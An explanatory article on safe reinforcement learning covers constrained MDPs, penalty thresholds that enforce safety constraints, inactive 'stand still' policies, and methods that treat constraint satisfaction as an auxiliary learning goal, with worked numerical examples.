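# Learning to satisfy constraints as an auxiliary goal in reinforcement learning

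## Rewards, costs and what it means for a policy to be safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Many tasks also restrict how the agent may act. For example, a delivery robot has to reach its destination without running into people. Designers often combine the task and its constraints into one score by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Alternatively, they can make satisfying the constraints a separate learning goal, which the agent pursues before the task or alongside it. This approach has no settled name, and researchers have worked on versions of it as safety pretraining, reward-free safe exploration, recovery learning and feasibility learning. They also mean different things by "safe".

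### States, actions and returns

A wheeled robot must cross a cluttered room to reach a marked goal. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, which consists of its position, its speed and its sensor readings of the room. It takes an action $a$, such as turning its wheels, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

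After each action the robot receives the main reward $r$, the signal for doing the task. It might be 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 at every other step. The robot's aim is a high discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen while the robot follows $\pi$. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. With that discount, a goal worth 1 contributes about 0.61 if the robot reaches it after 50 steps and about 0.13 after 200. The discount alone therefore gives the robot a reason to hurry, and so to pass close to the furniture.

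The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted return the robot can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the robot first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. A square next to the goal has a high value and a dead end behind a cupboard has a low one. Nobody hands these numbers to the robot, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate them. The critic learns from the fact that value is recursive:

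$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If the estimate on the left differs from the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, training moves the left side towards the right. Critic and policy then improve together: the critic scores actions, and the policy shifts probability towards the ones that score well.

### The cost signal and the cost limit

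OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated rooms in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among obstacles. Whenever the robot does something unsafe, it incurs a cost $c$, which the environment reports separately from the reward. In the simplest version, $c$ is 1 on every step in which the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The definitions given above for rewards also apply to costs, so a policy $\pi$ has a discounted total cost $J_c(\pi)$. There can also be a safety critic, which estimates the future cost, or in some papers the probability of future violations, after a given action in a given state.

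The most direct use of the cost is to subtract it. This gives the penalised reward,

$$r - p\,c,$$

with a fixed penalty weight $p$. Because returns are sums, the penalised return splits neatly into $J_r(\pi) - p\,J_c(\pi)$ as long as both signals use the same discount. OpenAI illustrates the weakness with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable, fine included. Choosing $p$ well is a problem in its own right.

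A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, states the requirement as a limit instead of a price:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The designer chooses the cost limit $d$, and the agent looks for the highest return among policies that stay under it. An exercise in Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies under a limit of 8. One earns a return of 90 at a cost of 12, and the other earns 70 at a cost of 5. The first is better under plain reward maximisation, but it exceeds the limit, so the second is the better policy in the CMDP. If the reward instead includes a penalty of $p$ per unit of cost, the policies score $90 - 12p$ and $70 - 5p$. The first then wins when $p$ is below $20/7$, or roughly 2.9, and the second wins when $p$ is above it. The designer could not have known this threshold without first knowing both policies.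 Lagrangian methods search for a suitable $p$ during training by raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost is under.

A policy is feasible if it respects the limit, but a feasible policy may not be useful. If the robot starts clear of all obstacles and nothing else in the room moves, standing still incurs zero cost and satisfies every limit. A policy like this, which meets the constraint by doing nothing useful, is an inactive safe policy. In a CMDP, only the main reward discourages such a policy, so a learning goal built only on the cost does not discourage it.

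*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, even where the algorithm works with discounted sums. A robot that touches something on one step in forty, at a cost of 1 each time, collects a cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only about 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted cost with a limit meant for the undiscounted sum would allow about ten times as many collisions as intended.

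*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, argues that CMDPs should be the standard way to state safety requirements. It considers the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. The paper accepts that costs need careful specification, but replies that people can supply data for learning costs just as they do for rewards. It also conjectures that cost functions should transfer between tasks better than reward functions, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. If so, learning the constraint separately is more worthwhile, because it can be reused on other tasks.

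### Safe when, and safe how often

Papers that report a safe agent can mean quite different things, partly because they differ on when the agent must be safe. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods whose policy is safe once training has converged from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. Suppose two robots train for a million steps and end up with identical policies, but one collides 1,000 times during training and the other 50,000 times. Testing the finished policies would not reveal this difference. It may not matter if the training took place in a simulator, but on a factory floor it would determine which method is better.

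According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommend also reporting the average cost over the whole of training, measured on all of the agent's actual experience rather than in separate test runs. This matters for methods that practise satisfying the constraint before learning the task, because they can shift collisions into the practice phase, where a count that starts with the task will miss them.

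Safety throughout training is hard to guarantee because an agent with no prior knowledge has to learn what a violation looks like. Zhao and colleagues describe two methods. One starts from a region of policies known to be safe and pushes the agent back whenever it strays, which requires much prior knowledge about the environment. The other starts from a single safe policy and widens the permitted set only as evidence comes in. Both make the agent explore less.

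The other difference concerns what the constraint forbids. The CMDP above limits an average. Many real requirements are bans that hold at every step:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le w \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Collision avoidance is the standard example of a constraint that must hold at every step. Zhao and colleagues add the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Dropping one glass violates this constraint even if the robot put down the previous thousand safely. A limit on delay in a communications network may only need to hold on average, since users may well tolerate an occasional slow packet.

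An average can also hide how violations cluster. If the limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot that hits one obstacle in every tenth episode meets it exactly, and so does a robot that hits nothing for 99 episodes and ten obstacles in the hundredth. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. None of them is right for every purpose. For example, one limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. If that limit is 5 per cent, the first robot fails (its probability is 10 per cent) and the second passes (1 per cent), although most people would probably rather be near the first.

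*FISAR* (2020) shows that banning violations in every state is equivalent to setting a cumulative cost limit of zero, provided the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise and is summed without discounting over a finite episode. Such a sum is zero only if every term is zero. The equivalence is hard to use in practice because a finite number of test episodes cannot establish that the true violation rate is zero. For example, a hundred episodes without a collision are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of nearly three collisions per hundred episodes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that most CMDP methods work with cumulative cost, so a result from that literature usually supports a claim about averages unless the paper says otherwise.

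### Constraint satisfaction as an auxiliary goal

An auxiliary goal in reinforcement learning is a learning target other than the main reward, which the agent pursues because it helps with the main one. It can help by leading the agent to parts of the environment it would otherwise reach late or never, or by training network layers that the main policy also uses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) gave an agent two extra tasks while it learned video games and three-dimensional mazes. It had to predict the next reward from the last three frames, and to learn side policies that changed the pixels in each part of the image as much as possible. The side policies never chose the agent's moves, but they shared the early layers of its network, and those layers learned to pick out useful features even when the agent received no main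 reward. Together with extra training of the value function on stored experience, these tasks raised the agent's performance in the mazes from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's, and it learned about ten times faster.

Constraint satisfaction fits this pattern imperfectly. A designer can drop reward prediction when it stops helping, and some methods automatically reduce the weight of auxiliary tasks that have begun to interfere, but a constraint has to stay. In navigation, Roy points out, avoiding obstacles is more than a hint towards the goal, because an acceptable policy must both avoid them and reach the goal. The constraint also changes which policy is best, whereas a good hint only changes how fast the agent finds it. Keeping the cost low as an auxiliary goal is therefore meant both to help the agent learn the task and to keep its policy within the constraint, and a method can do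 well at one and badly at the other.

An agent can treat constraint satisfaction as an auxiliary goal by predicting it, by learning a policy for it first, or by optimising it alongside the task.

Prediction is closest to the original idea. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes earlier systems that learn a compact description of the state partly by predicting cost, or by keeping the description consistent with what is feasible from each state. Other systems use the prediction directly. In *SIGN* (2025), a drone that must fly to the place shown in a photograph trains a collision predictor in the same loop as its policy. The predictor takes the current depth image and the proposed action, and the drone corrects the action when it is in danger. A component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them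 out is called a shield. The first version of the predictor learned from labels that recorded only "collision" or "no collision", and its predicted probability of collision did not rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle. A cost signal that is adequate for counting violations may therefore be a poor training signal.

Constraint-first training trains a policy on the cost before the main reward appears, and task-first training reverses the order. *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (2023) trains what it calls a feasibility policy, a network that turns a state and a random input into an action and is meant to produce all the permitted actions and no others. A second policy then learns the task by choosing the input. For the robot in the cluttered room, the first network would supply every move that avoids a collision and the second would pick the move that leads to the goal.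 This approach requires a model that checks whether an action is permitted, but the feasibility policy can learn from that model without acting in the real environment, and it can serve several tasks under the same constraint. A follow-up, *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), trains on partial states that contain only what matters for feasibility, so the robot would see the obstacles but not the goal.

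The simplest way to optimise for both the task and the constraints is to add a constraint term to the task reward. *CARL* (2026), which trains language models to write plans, adds a reward for sensitivity to the constraints, weighted by $\alpha$. This has nearly the same structure as a penalised reward, except that the weighted term is added instead of subtracted, so it counts as an auxiliary goal only in a weak sense. Satisfying constraints is more clearly an auxiliary goal when the cost has its own critic or limit and the agent learns from it as a separate target.

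Some methods combine these approaches. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a task policy with auxiliary rewards while a separate recovery policy leads the agent away from risky states. In tests after training, the task policies trained with auxiliary rewards violated the constraint significantly less often than the policy trained on the original reward, but earned slightly less reward.

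## How a penalty encodes a constraint, and why learning from it can stall

A designer may not need a separate learning goal, because in theory a penalty alone can enforce the constraint. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, for constraints that forbid failure outright, a large enough fixed penalty makes the best policy for the penalised reward the same as the best safe policy. But an agent still has to find this policy by trial and error.

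### When a finite penalty is enough

The theorem begins with a failure set, which contains the states the agent must never enter. For the wheeled robot, these are the states in which it touches an obstacle. The agent must look more than one step ahead to avoid them, because failure can become unavoidable well before it happens. Suppose the robot is heading at 2 metres per second for a wall that is 1.5 metres away and too wide to steer around. If it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever it does. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure for ever, so it excludes states like this one. A policy counts as safe if it never fails from any state in the kernel.

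Let $G(s,\pi)$ be the discounted main reward that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$. Let $\rho(s,\pi)$ be the discounted cost, where the agent incurs a cost of 1 on entering the failure set. Failure ends the episode, so $\rho$ equals $\gamma^t$ if the policy fails at step $t$ and 0 if it never fails. In the constrained task, the agent maximises $G$ using safe policies only. The penalised task drops that restriction and subtracts a penalty instead:

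$$V_p(s) = \max_\pi \left[\,G(s,\pi) - p\,\rho(s,\pi)\,\right].$$

Massiani and colleagues show that when the penalty $p$ exceeds some finite threshold $p^\star$, every optimal policy for the penalised task is safe and also optimal for the constrained task. They call $V_p$ a safe value function when this holds. A designer who is unsure of the threshold could therefore, in theory, choose a very large penalty.

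The proof compares states inside the kernel with states outside it. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so the value of a state in the kernel is at least the best safe return, however large $p$ becomes. Outside the kernel, every policy eventually fails and incurs the penalty, so the values there fall without limit as $p$ grows. Once $p$ is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying, even counting the reward for the step that leaves. An optimal policy then stays in the kernel and never incurs the penalty, so it maximises only the main reward.

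This argument assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The main reward must be bounded, because otherwise a doomed agent might collect enough to outweigh any penalty. The agent must start inside the kernel, and there must be an upper limit on how long it can delay failure once outside. Finally, failure must be absorbing, so that the agent earns nothing afterwards. According to the paper, this last assumption can be dropped if the threshold is raised to cover whatever the agent could still earn after failing, which discounting keeps finite.

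### Why delayed failure needs a larger penalty

Take a discount of 0.9 and a safe policy that earns 1 per step for ever, for a return of 10. A risky policy earns 5 per step for three steps and then fails. Its return is

$$5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) - 0.9^3 p = 13.55 - 0.729\,p,$$

so the penalty must exceed about 4.87 to make the safe policy better. If the failure comes after ten steps, the return is $32.57 - 0.349\,p$ and the penalty must exceed about 64.7. The general condition for failure after $n$ steps is $p > 40/0.9^n - 50$.

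| Steps before failure | Return before the penalty | Discount on the penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.55 | 0.729 | 4.87 |
| 10 | 32.57 | 0.349 | 64.7 |
| 20 | 43.92 | 0.122 | 279 |
| 50 | 49.74 | 0.005 | 7,711 |

Delay raises the threshold because the agent earns more before it fails and because discounting shrinks a later penalty. Between three and ten steps, the extra earnings matter more than the discount. If the agent still earned only 13.55, a penalty of about 10.2 would be enough at ten steps. Between 20 and 50 steps, the earnings hardly grow, but the threshold rises almost 28-fold, mostly because of the discount.

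Massiani and colleagues give a general formula with the same exponential dependence on delay:

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}} - r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the longest possible time to failure once the agent has left the kernel, and $R$ is the highest main reward available outside it. The highest reward for an action that leaves the kernel or stays outside it is $r_{\text{out}}$, the lowest reward for an action that stays inside is $r_{\text{in}}$, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the constrained task. In the three-step example, the first step takes the agent out of the kernel, so $T$ is 2 and the formula gives 9.87. This is more than the 4.87 calculated above because the formula includes one more reward of 5 at the moment of failure. A penalty above $p^\star$ is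 sufficient, but a smaller one may be enough. Designers can rarely calculate either number, since they seldom know the kernel or the longest time to failure.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar argument, but in its version an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses a fixed amount on every later step. In the three-step example, losing about 0.49 per step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 4.87.

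The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the main reward. *Safe Value Functions* includes a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. The values of its states can be computed by brute force, here with a discount factor of 0.6. If the satellite earns 1 at its target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty works. If it earns 1 whenever its height is about right, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because a satellite that is already certain to fail can earn rewards as it passes through that height. A reward that instead discourages high speeds and thruster use needs a penalty of at least 136, because it makes some safe states unattractive. Designers use denser rewards like these because agents learn slowly from sparse ones, but they can make the penalty harder to set.

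Applying the penalty earlier reduces the problem. In the ten-step example, if the designer can recognise that the agent is doomed after its first step and applies the penalty then, the threshold drops from 64.7 to about 25, even though the agent still collects rewards until it fails. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. This requires a way to recognise doomed states, which a safety critic can learn to do.

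### Random dynamics and permitted risk

If a wheel can slip and send the robot into an obstacle from anywhere in the room, no policy is certain to avoid failure, so the viability kernel is empty. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to states from which an agent can avoid failure under any disturbance, but do not prove it. If there are no such states, they suggest limiting the risk of failure instead of banning it.

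*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as safe if it makes the probability of ending in failure as low as possible, so the definition still works when some risk is unavoidable. The paper studies tasks without discounting in which every episode ends at a goal or in failure. Suppose one policy fails 10 per cent of the time, and another fails 11 per cent of the time but otherwise earns 1 more on average. The penalty must exceed $1/0.01 = 100$ for the agent to prefer the safer policy. With the same difference in earnings, a penalty just above 1 would be enough if one policy always succeeded and the other always failed. Similarly, the paper's formula for a sufficient penalty multiplies the range of the rewards by the longest expected time to the end of an episode, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of avoiding failure. As the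 environment becomes more random and those choices matter less, this penalty grows without limit.

They tested this on a small grid with a patch of lava, where a random move sometimes replaced the one the agent chose. Their algorithm sets the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. The final penalty was larger when they raised the share of random moves from zero to a half. The failure rate also rose, and no penalty could have prevented this entirely because the agent started next to the lava. In a simulated room with a single large pillar, more randomness made little difference to failures or returns, so the effect depends on how close to danger the agent has to go.

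The theorem also covers only bans, not limits that permit some risk. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with a discount of 0.1 in which the agent can stay put and earn nothing or take a step that earns 1 and leads to failure. If the constraint allows a discounted risk of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky step 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same penalised return, so maximising that return doesn't single out 10 per cent. A fixed penalty therefore works well for a ban, but it can fail to encode the positive cost limit of a typical CMDP.

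Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The bonus keeps the agent exploring, but it also leaves every action with some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty can make the policy exactly safe. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough penalty still pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any level the designer chooses. They also proved that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe. An agent that always takes its most likely action after training would therefore be safe. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, the weight on the entropy bonus, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty.

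### Why a sufficient penalty can still stop learning

These results describe policies that are already optimal and don't cover how long an agent takes to find one. They also assume exact values for every state, but most agents estimate values with a neural network, where an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues point out that their proof then no longer holds, because values inside and outside the kernel don't change independently. They leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

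If the penalty is 1,000 and the safe return is 10, a critic error of 1 per cent of the penalty is as large as the entire safe return. Training usually reduces squared errors, so it mostly corrects errors on the rare, huge penalties and does little to resolve the small differences between safe actions. The network may also assign some of the penalty to safe states that resemble unsafe ones, such as a gap between two chairs that is just wide enough for the robot. *Viability of Future Actions* warns that very high penalties may make learned value functions numerically unstable, though its experiments do not measure this.

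A large penalty can also hinder exploration, leading to the inactive safe policy even when that policy is far from optimal. Early in training, the robot in the cluttered room rarely reaches its goal and often hits things. Suppose it succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, for a discounted reward of 0.61 each time, and collides once in 30 per cent of them. With a penalty of 10 and no discount on collisions, the average return per attempt is about $0.03 - 3$, or $-2.97$, while standing still returns 0. The optimal policy reaches the goal without a collision and earns 0.61, but the agent has not found it yet, and its experience so far favours standing still. Once it stops moving, it gathers no experience that could change its estimates.

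Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) state in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that large negative rewards can destabilise training and produce agents that refuse to move, but they do not test the claim. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested it more directly in the lava grid, using penalties between 0 and 5 with a quarter of the moves random. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. In this simple grid, the agent stored a separate value for every state and action, so the slowdown did not come from a neural network.

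Other experiments vary something related to a reward penalty rather than the penalty itself. One example is CAP, short for "conservative and adaptive penalty", which Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed for agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. The model may underestimate the cost of an action, so CAP adds a margin for the model's uncertainty $u$ and requires that

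$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le d.$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is about things it has not yet learned to predict. Choosing $\kappa$ is similar to choosing $p$, although $\kappa$ does not subtract anything from the main reward. Ma and colleagues tried fixed weights of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and on a racing car that sees the track from above and must never skid. In both tasks, weights of 0 and 0.1 led to high costs and many violations during training, while a weight of 10 largely prevented the agent from learning the task.

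They also compared fixed weights on 100 randomly generated grids. The average cost was under the limit from the second round of training, but violations kept accumulating because a weight that was too high for some grids was too low for others. CAP instead raises $\kappa$ when the measured cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. It never violated the constraint on any of the 100 grids and came close to the best possible return. On the harder racing car task, CAP still violated the constraint in about 93 of roughly 200 training episodes, partly because an agent that starts with no driving experience has to skid before it can learn what causes skidding.

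On the same racing task, a Lagrangian method that Ma and colleagues included for comparison seems to have learned a safe but inactive policy. After a million steps, its car had a cost of zero and a return of $-3.2$, while a car taking random actions had a return of 3.9. Ma and colleagues do not describe how the trained car drove, but a car that never skids and does worse than random has probably learned to do very little. CAP reached a return of 21.7 with a cost of 0.4, so driving and avoiding skids were compatible on this task.

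A large cost can slow training even when it leaves the underlying problem unchanged. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot hand with 24 joints to pick up a ball and carry it to a target. The hand incurred a cost whenever it strayed outside a cylinder around the straight line to the ball. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected cost under a limit at every update, and varied the cost of each violation. They scaled the limit to match, so a cost of 0.1 with a limit of 2.5 and a cost of 10 with a limit of 250 both allowed 25 violations. Multiplying the cost and the limit by the same number does not change which policies are allowed or which is best. Training nevertheless took longer with higher costs, while violations fell at about the same rate. The slowdown must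 therefore come from the learning process, possibly because the network that estimates costs has to fit much larger numbers, although Jain and colleagues do not investigate this explanation.

They also trained an agent with a small penalty of 0.01 per violation subtracted from its reward. This agent violated the constraint more often than the CPO agent, both during and after training, although each completed the task at least 95 per cent of the time. A designer who looks only at task performance can therefore easily miss that a penalty is too small to enforce the constraint.

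Inactivity can have causes other than the penalty. In *Viability of Future Actions*, a simulated one-legged robot earned a reward for hopping forward and another for staying upright, with a penalty of 500 for falling. With this same penalty, training at higher temperatures sometimes produced a robot that hopped and sometimes one that stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright. Fewer actions are safe near a fall, so an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its options open has a reason to stay well away from movements that might make it fall. Standing still was probably also the policy that coped best with disturbances, so it might have satisfied a designer who wanted only robustness.

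### Changing when the penalty applies

Designers can avoid some of these problems by learning the penalty weight during training or by adding the penalty only after the agent can do the task. Another option is to change how the penalty depends on the cost. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called IP3O, in which the penalty grows smoothly as the cost approaches the limit and passes it. If $x$ is the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is a fixed weight $\eta$ times

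$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\right) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

When the cost is below the limit, $f$ is negative, so the agent earns a small bonus for being safe. Before weighting, this bonus never exceeds $\alpha$. The slope of $f$ determines how strongly each update pushes the policy towards lower costs. Above the limit the slope is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it is about 0.37 when the cost is half a unit under the limit and about 0.02 when it is two units under. A policy that is already well inside the limit therefore gains almost nothing by becoming more cautious. A bonus with a constant slope would keep rewarding extra caution, and Hazra and colleagues warn that this could outweigh the main reward. They give the example of a robot that has to get past a pond to reach its goal but stays so far from the water that it never arrives.

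IP3O's penalty increases gradually with the cost, while $\eta$ stays fixed during training. As in *Safe Value Functions*, the method has a finite threshold. Under certain conditions, if $\eta$ is at least as large as the best Lagrange multiplier, the policy that training converges to also solves the constrained problem. In tests on four simulated robots with speed limits, IP3O stayed within the cost limit of 25. Two other methods earned higher returns on two of the robots but exceeded the cost limit. Hazra and colleagues attribute the lower returns of earlier penalty methods to an abrupt change in the penalty's slope at the cost limit.

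*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts the penalty before the limit, but with a logarithmic curve. Well under the limit, the curve's slope is inversely proportional to the remaining margin, so halving the margin doubles the pressure to reduce the cost. Close to the limit, the curve becomes a straight line, which keeps the penalty finite if the agent crosses the limit. The method also adds an exploration bonus, but only near the limit and only when a change in the policy would reduce the cost.

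Both methods consider a policy's average cost, not the cost of individual episodes. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, penalise only the episodes that go over the limit. To make this possible, they add the running cost to the state, so that the agent can act differently in the same position depending on how much of the limit it has used. While the running cost is within the limit, the agent receives the main reward unchanged. When the running cost goes over, the agent is penalised for all the cost so far, and then for each further cost as it occurs.

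Jiang and colleagues illustrate the advantage of penalizing only the routes over the limit with an example that has three routes and a cost limit of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. Each route must keep a probability of at least 10 per cent, so the safest policy takes the third route 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary penalty $p$ applies to the cost of every route, so the agent prefers the safe route only if $3 - 3p > 8 - 5p$, which requires a penalty above 2.5. If the penalty applies only to the routes over the limit, the condition is $3 > 8 - 5p$, which holds for any penalty above 1. Raising the penalty in small steps, Jiang and colleagues found the safe policy at 2.6 with the ordinary penalty and at 1.1 with the restricted one.

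They also prove that, with a large enough penalty, the best policy for the augmented task keeps its expected cost within the limit. This is weaker than the result of *Safe Value Functions*, since the policy may be more cautious than the constraint requires and get a lower return than the constraint allows. The required penalty is the gap between the best return without the constraint and the best return with no episode over the limit, divided by a measure of slack. If some policy's cost exactly equals the limit in every episode, the slack is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty.

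In a grid with pits, the method worked well with penalties of 1, 5 and 10, so it tolerated at least a tenfold error in the penalty on this task. A penalty of 0.001 did hardly better than none. The method also handles delayed violations by dividing each penalty by $\gamma^t$, which cancels the discount. However, this division can make late penalties very large. At step 100 it multiplies them by about 2.7 for a discount of 0.99, but by more than 37,000 for a discount of 0.9, which could bring back the problem of fitting very large values.

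*Safe Value Functions* also considers the case where the main reward is zero everywhere. The threshold $p^\star$ is then zero, so any positive penalty gives a safe value function. States in the viability kernel have a value of 0 and all others have a negative value, so the agent can identify the kernel from its values. An agent that learns about the constraint separately therefore doesn't need a penalty balanced against a reward. But every safe policy is optimal in this setting, including the inactive one.

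## Why satisfying the constraint can serve the main reward

Training on the cost alone might help an agent learn the task, though it can also leave the agent standing still. It could help in three ways, each only under certain conditions. The best policy is safe, so an agent that has already learned to stay safe has fewer policies to search. A change that makes the policy safer may also make it better at the task. An agent that fails less often may gather more useful experience.

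### How safety narrows the search

Massiani and colleagues proved that, for bans on failure in deterministic environments, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy for the penalised reward safe. An agent can then rule out every unsafe policy without ruling out the best one. Suppose the robot in the cluttered room chooses between four actions at each of ten steps. One action is to wait, and in every position exactly one of the other three causes a collision. Of the $4^{10}$ (about 1.05 million) possible sequences of actions, only $3^{10}$ (59,049) are safe. Over 50 steps, only about one sequence in 1.8 million is safe. Learning which actions are unsafe helps the agent only if it takes less experience than it later saves.

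Safety is necessary for an optimal policy but not sufficient, since waiting ten times is also one of the 59,049 safe sequences.

The argument is also weaker when the constraint permits some cost. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks where every policy with the highest unconstrained return breaks the cost limit. It proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the best policy that respects the limit has a cost exactly equal to it. The proof relies on mixing policies, which Bista's exercise can illustrate. The limit there is 8, and one policy has a return of 90 at a cost of 12, while another has a return of 70 at a cost of 5. An agent that followed the first in three episodes out of seven and the second in the rest would have an average cost of exactly 8 and an average return of about 78.6. Any policy whose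 cost is below the limit can be improved this way, so it cannot be the best. An agent that has learned to bring its cost to zero is therefore too cautious, and has to unlearn some of that caution when it turns to the task. This problem disappears if the limit is zero and costs are never negative.

### What a step towards lower cost does to the return

Most of the agents discussed here learn by small changes to the weights of a policy network. The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change that increases it fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main return $J_r$, and let $h$ be the direction that lowers the cost $J_c$ fastest, which is the negative of the cost's gradient. The penalised return $J_r - p\,J_c$ then has the gradient $g + p\,h$. If training changes the weights by a small step $\varepsilon h$, the penalised return changes by approximately

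$$\varepsilon\, h \cdot (g + p\,h) = \varepsilon\left(g \cdot h + p\,|h|^2\right).$$

The step therefore improves the penalised return whenever

$$p > -\frac{g \cdot h}{|h|^2}.$$

The dot product $g \cdot h$ is positive if the two directions are less than 90° apart. The step then raises the main return as well as lowering the cost, and the threshold is negative, so the step raises the penalised return whatever the penalty. If the directions are more than 90° apart, the step lowers the main return by $\varepsilon\,|g \cdot h|$ and the cost by $\varepsilon\,|h|^2$. The threshold is then the amount of main return that the agent gives up for each unit of cost it removes, and the step raises the penalised return if the penalty is higher than this amount.

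For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which are about 127° apart. Here $g \cdot h = -0.6$ and $|h|^2 = 1$, so the threshold is 0.6. A step along $h$ lowers the main return at a rate of 0.6 whatever the penalty $p$ is, but its effect on the penalised return depends on $p$. The effect of a step along $g$ on the penalised return also depends on $p$, because the step raises the main return at a rate of 1 and the cost at a rate of 0.6.

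| Penalty weight $p$ | Change in penalised return along $g$ | Change in penalised return along $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +1.4 |

A step aimed only at lowering the cost reduces the penalised return when the penalty is 0.5, and a step aimed only at improving the task reduces it when the penalty is 2. Both steps increase it when the penalty is between 0.6 and about 1.67. Lowering the cost is therefore more likely to raise the penalised return than the main return, and with a heavy enough penalty it always raises the penalised return. A finding that safety training helped means much less if the researchers measured the penalised return than if they measured the main return alone.

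The step that lowers the cost may also raise the main return, depending on the task. A robot that gets stuck against a chair loses time and incurs a cost, so learning to steer around chairs probably raises the return as well as lowering the cost. But if a robot gets more reward for running faster and must stay under a speed limit, the two goals conflict directly once it reaches the limit.

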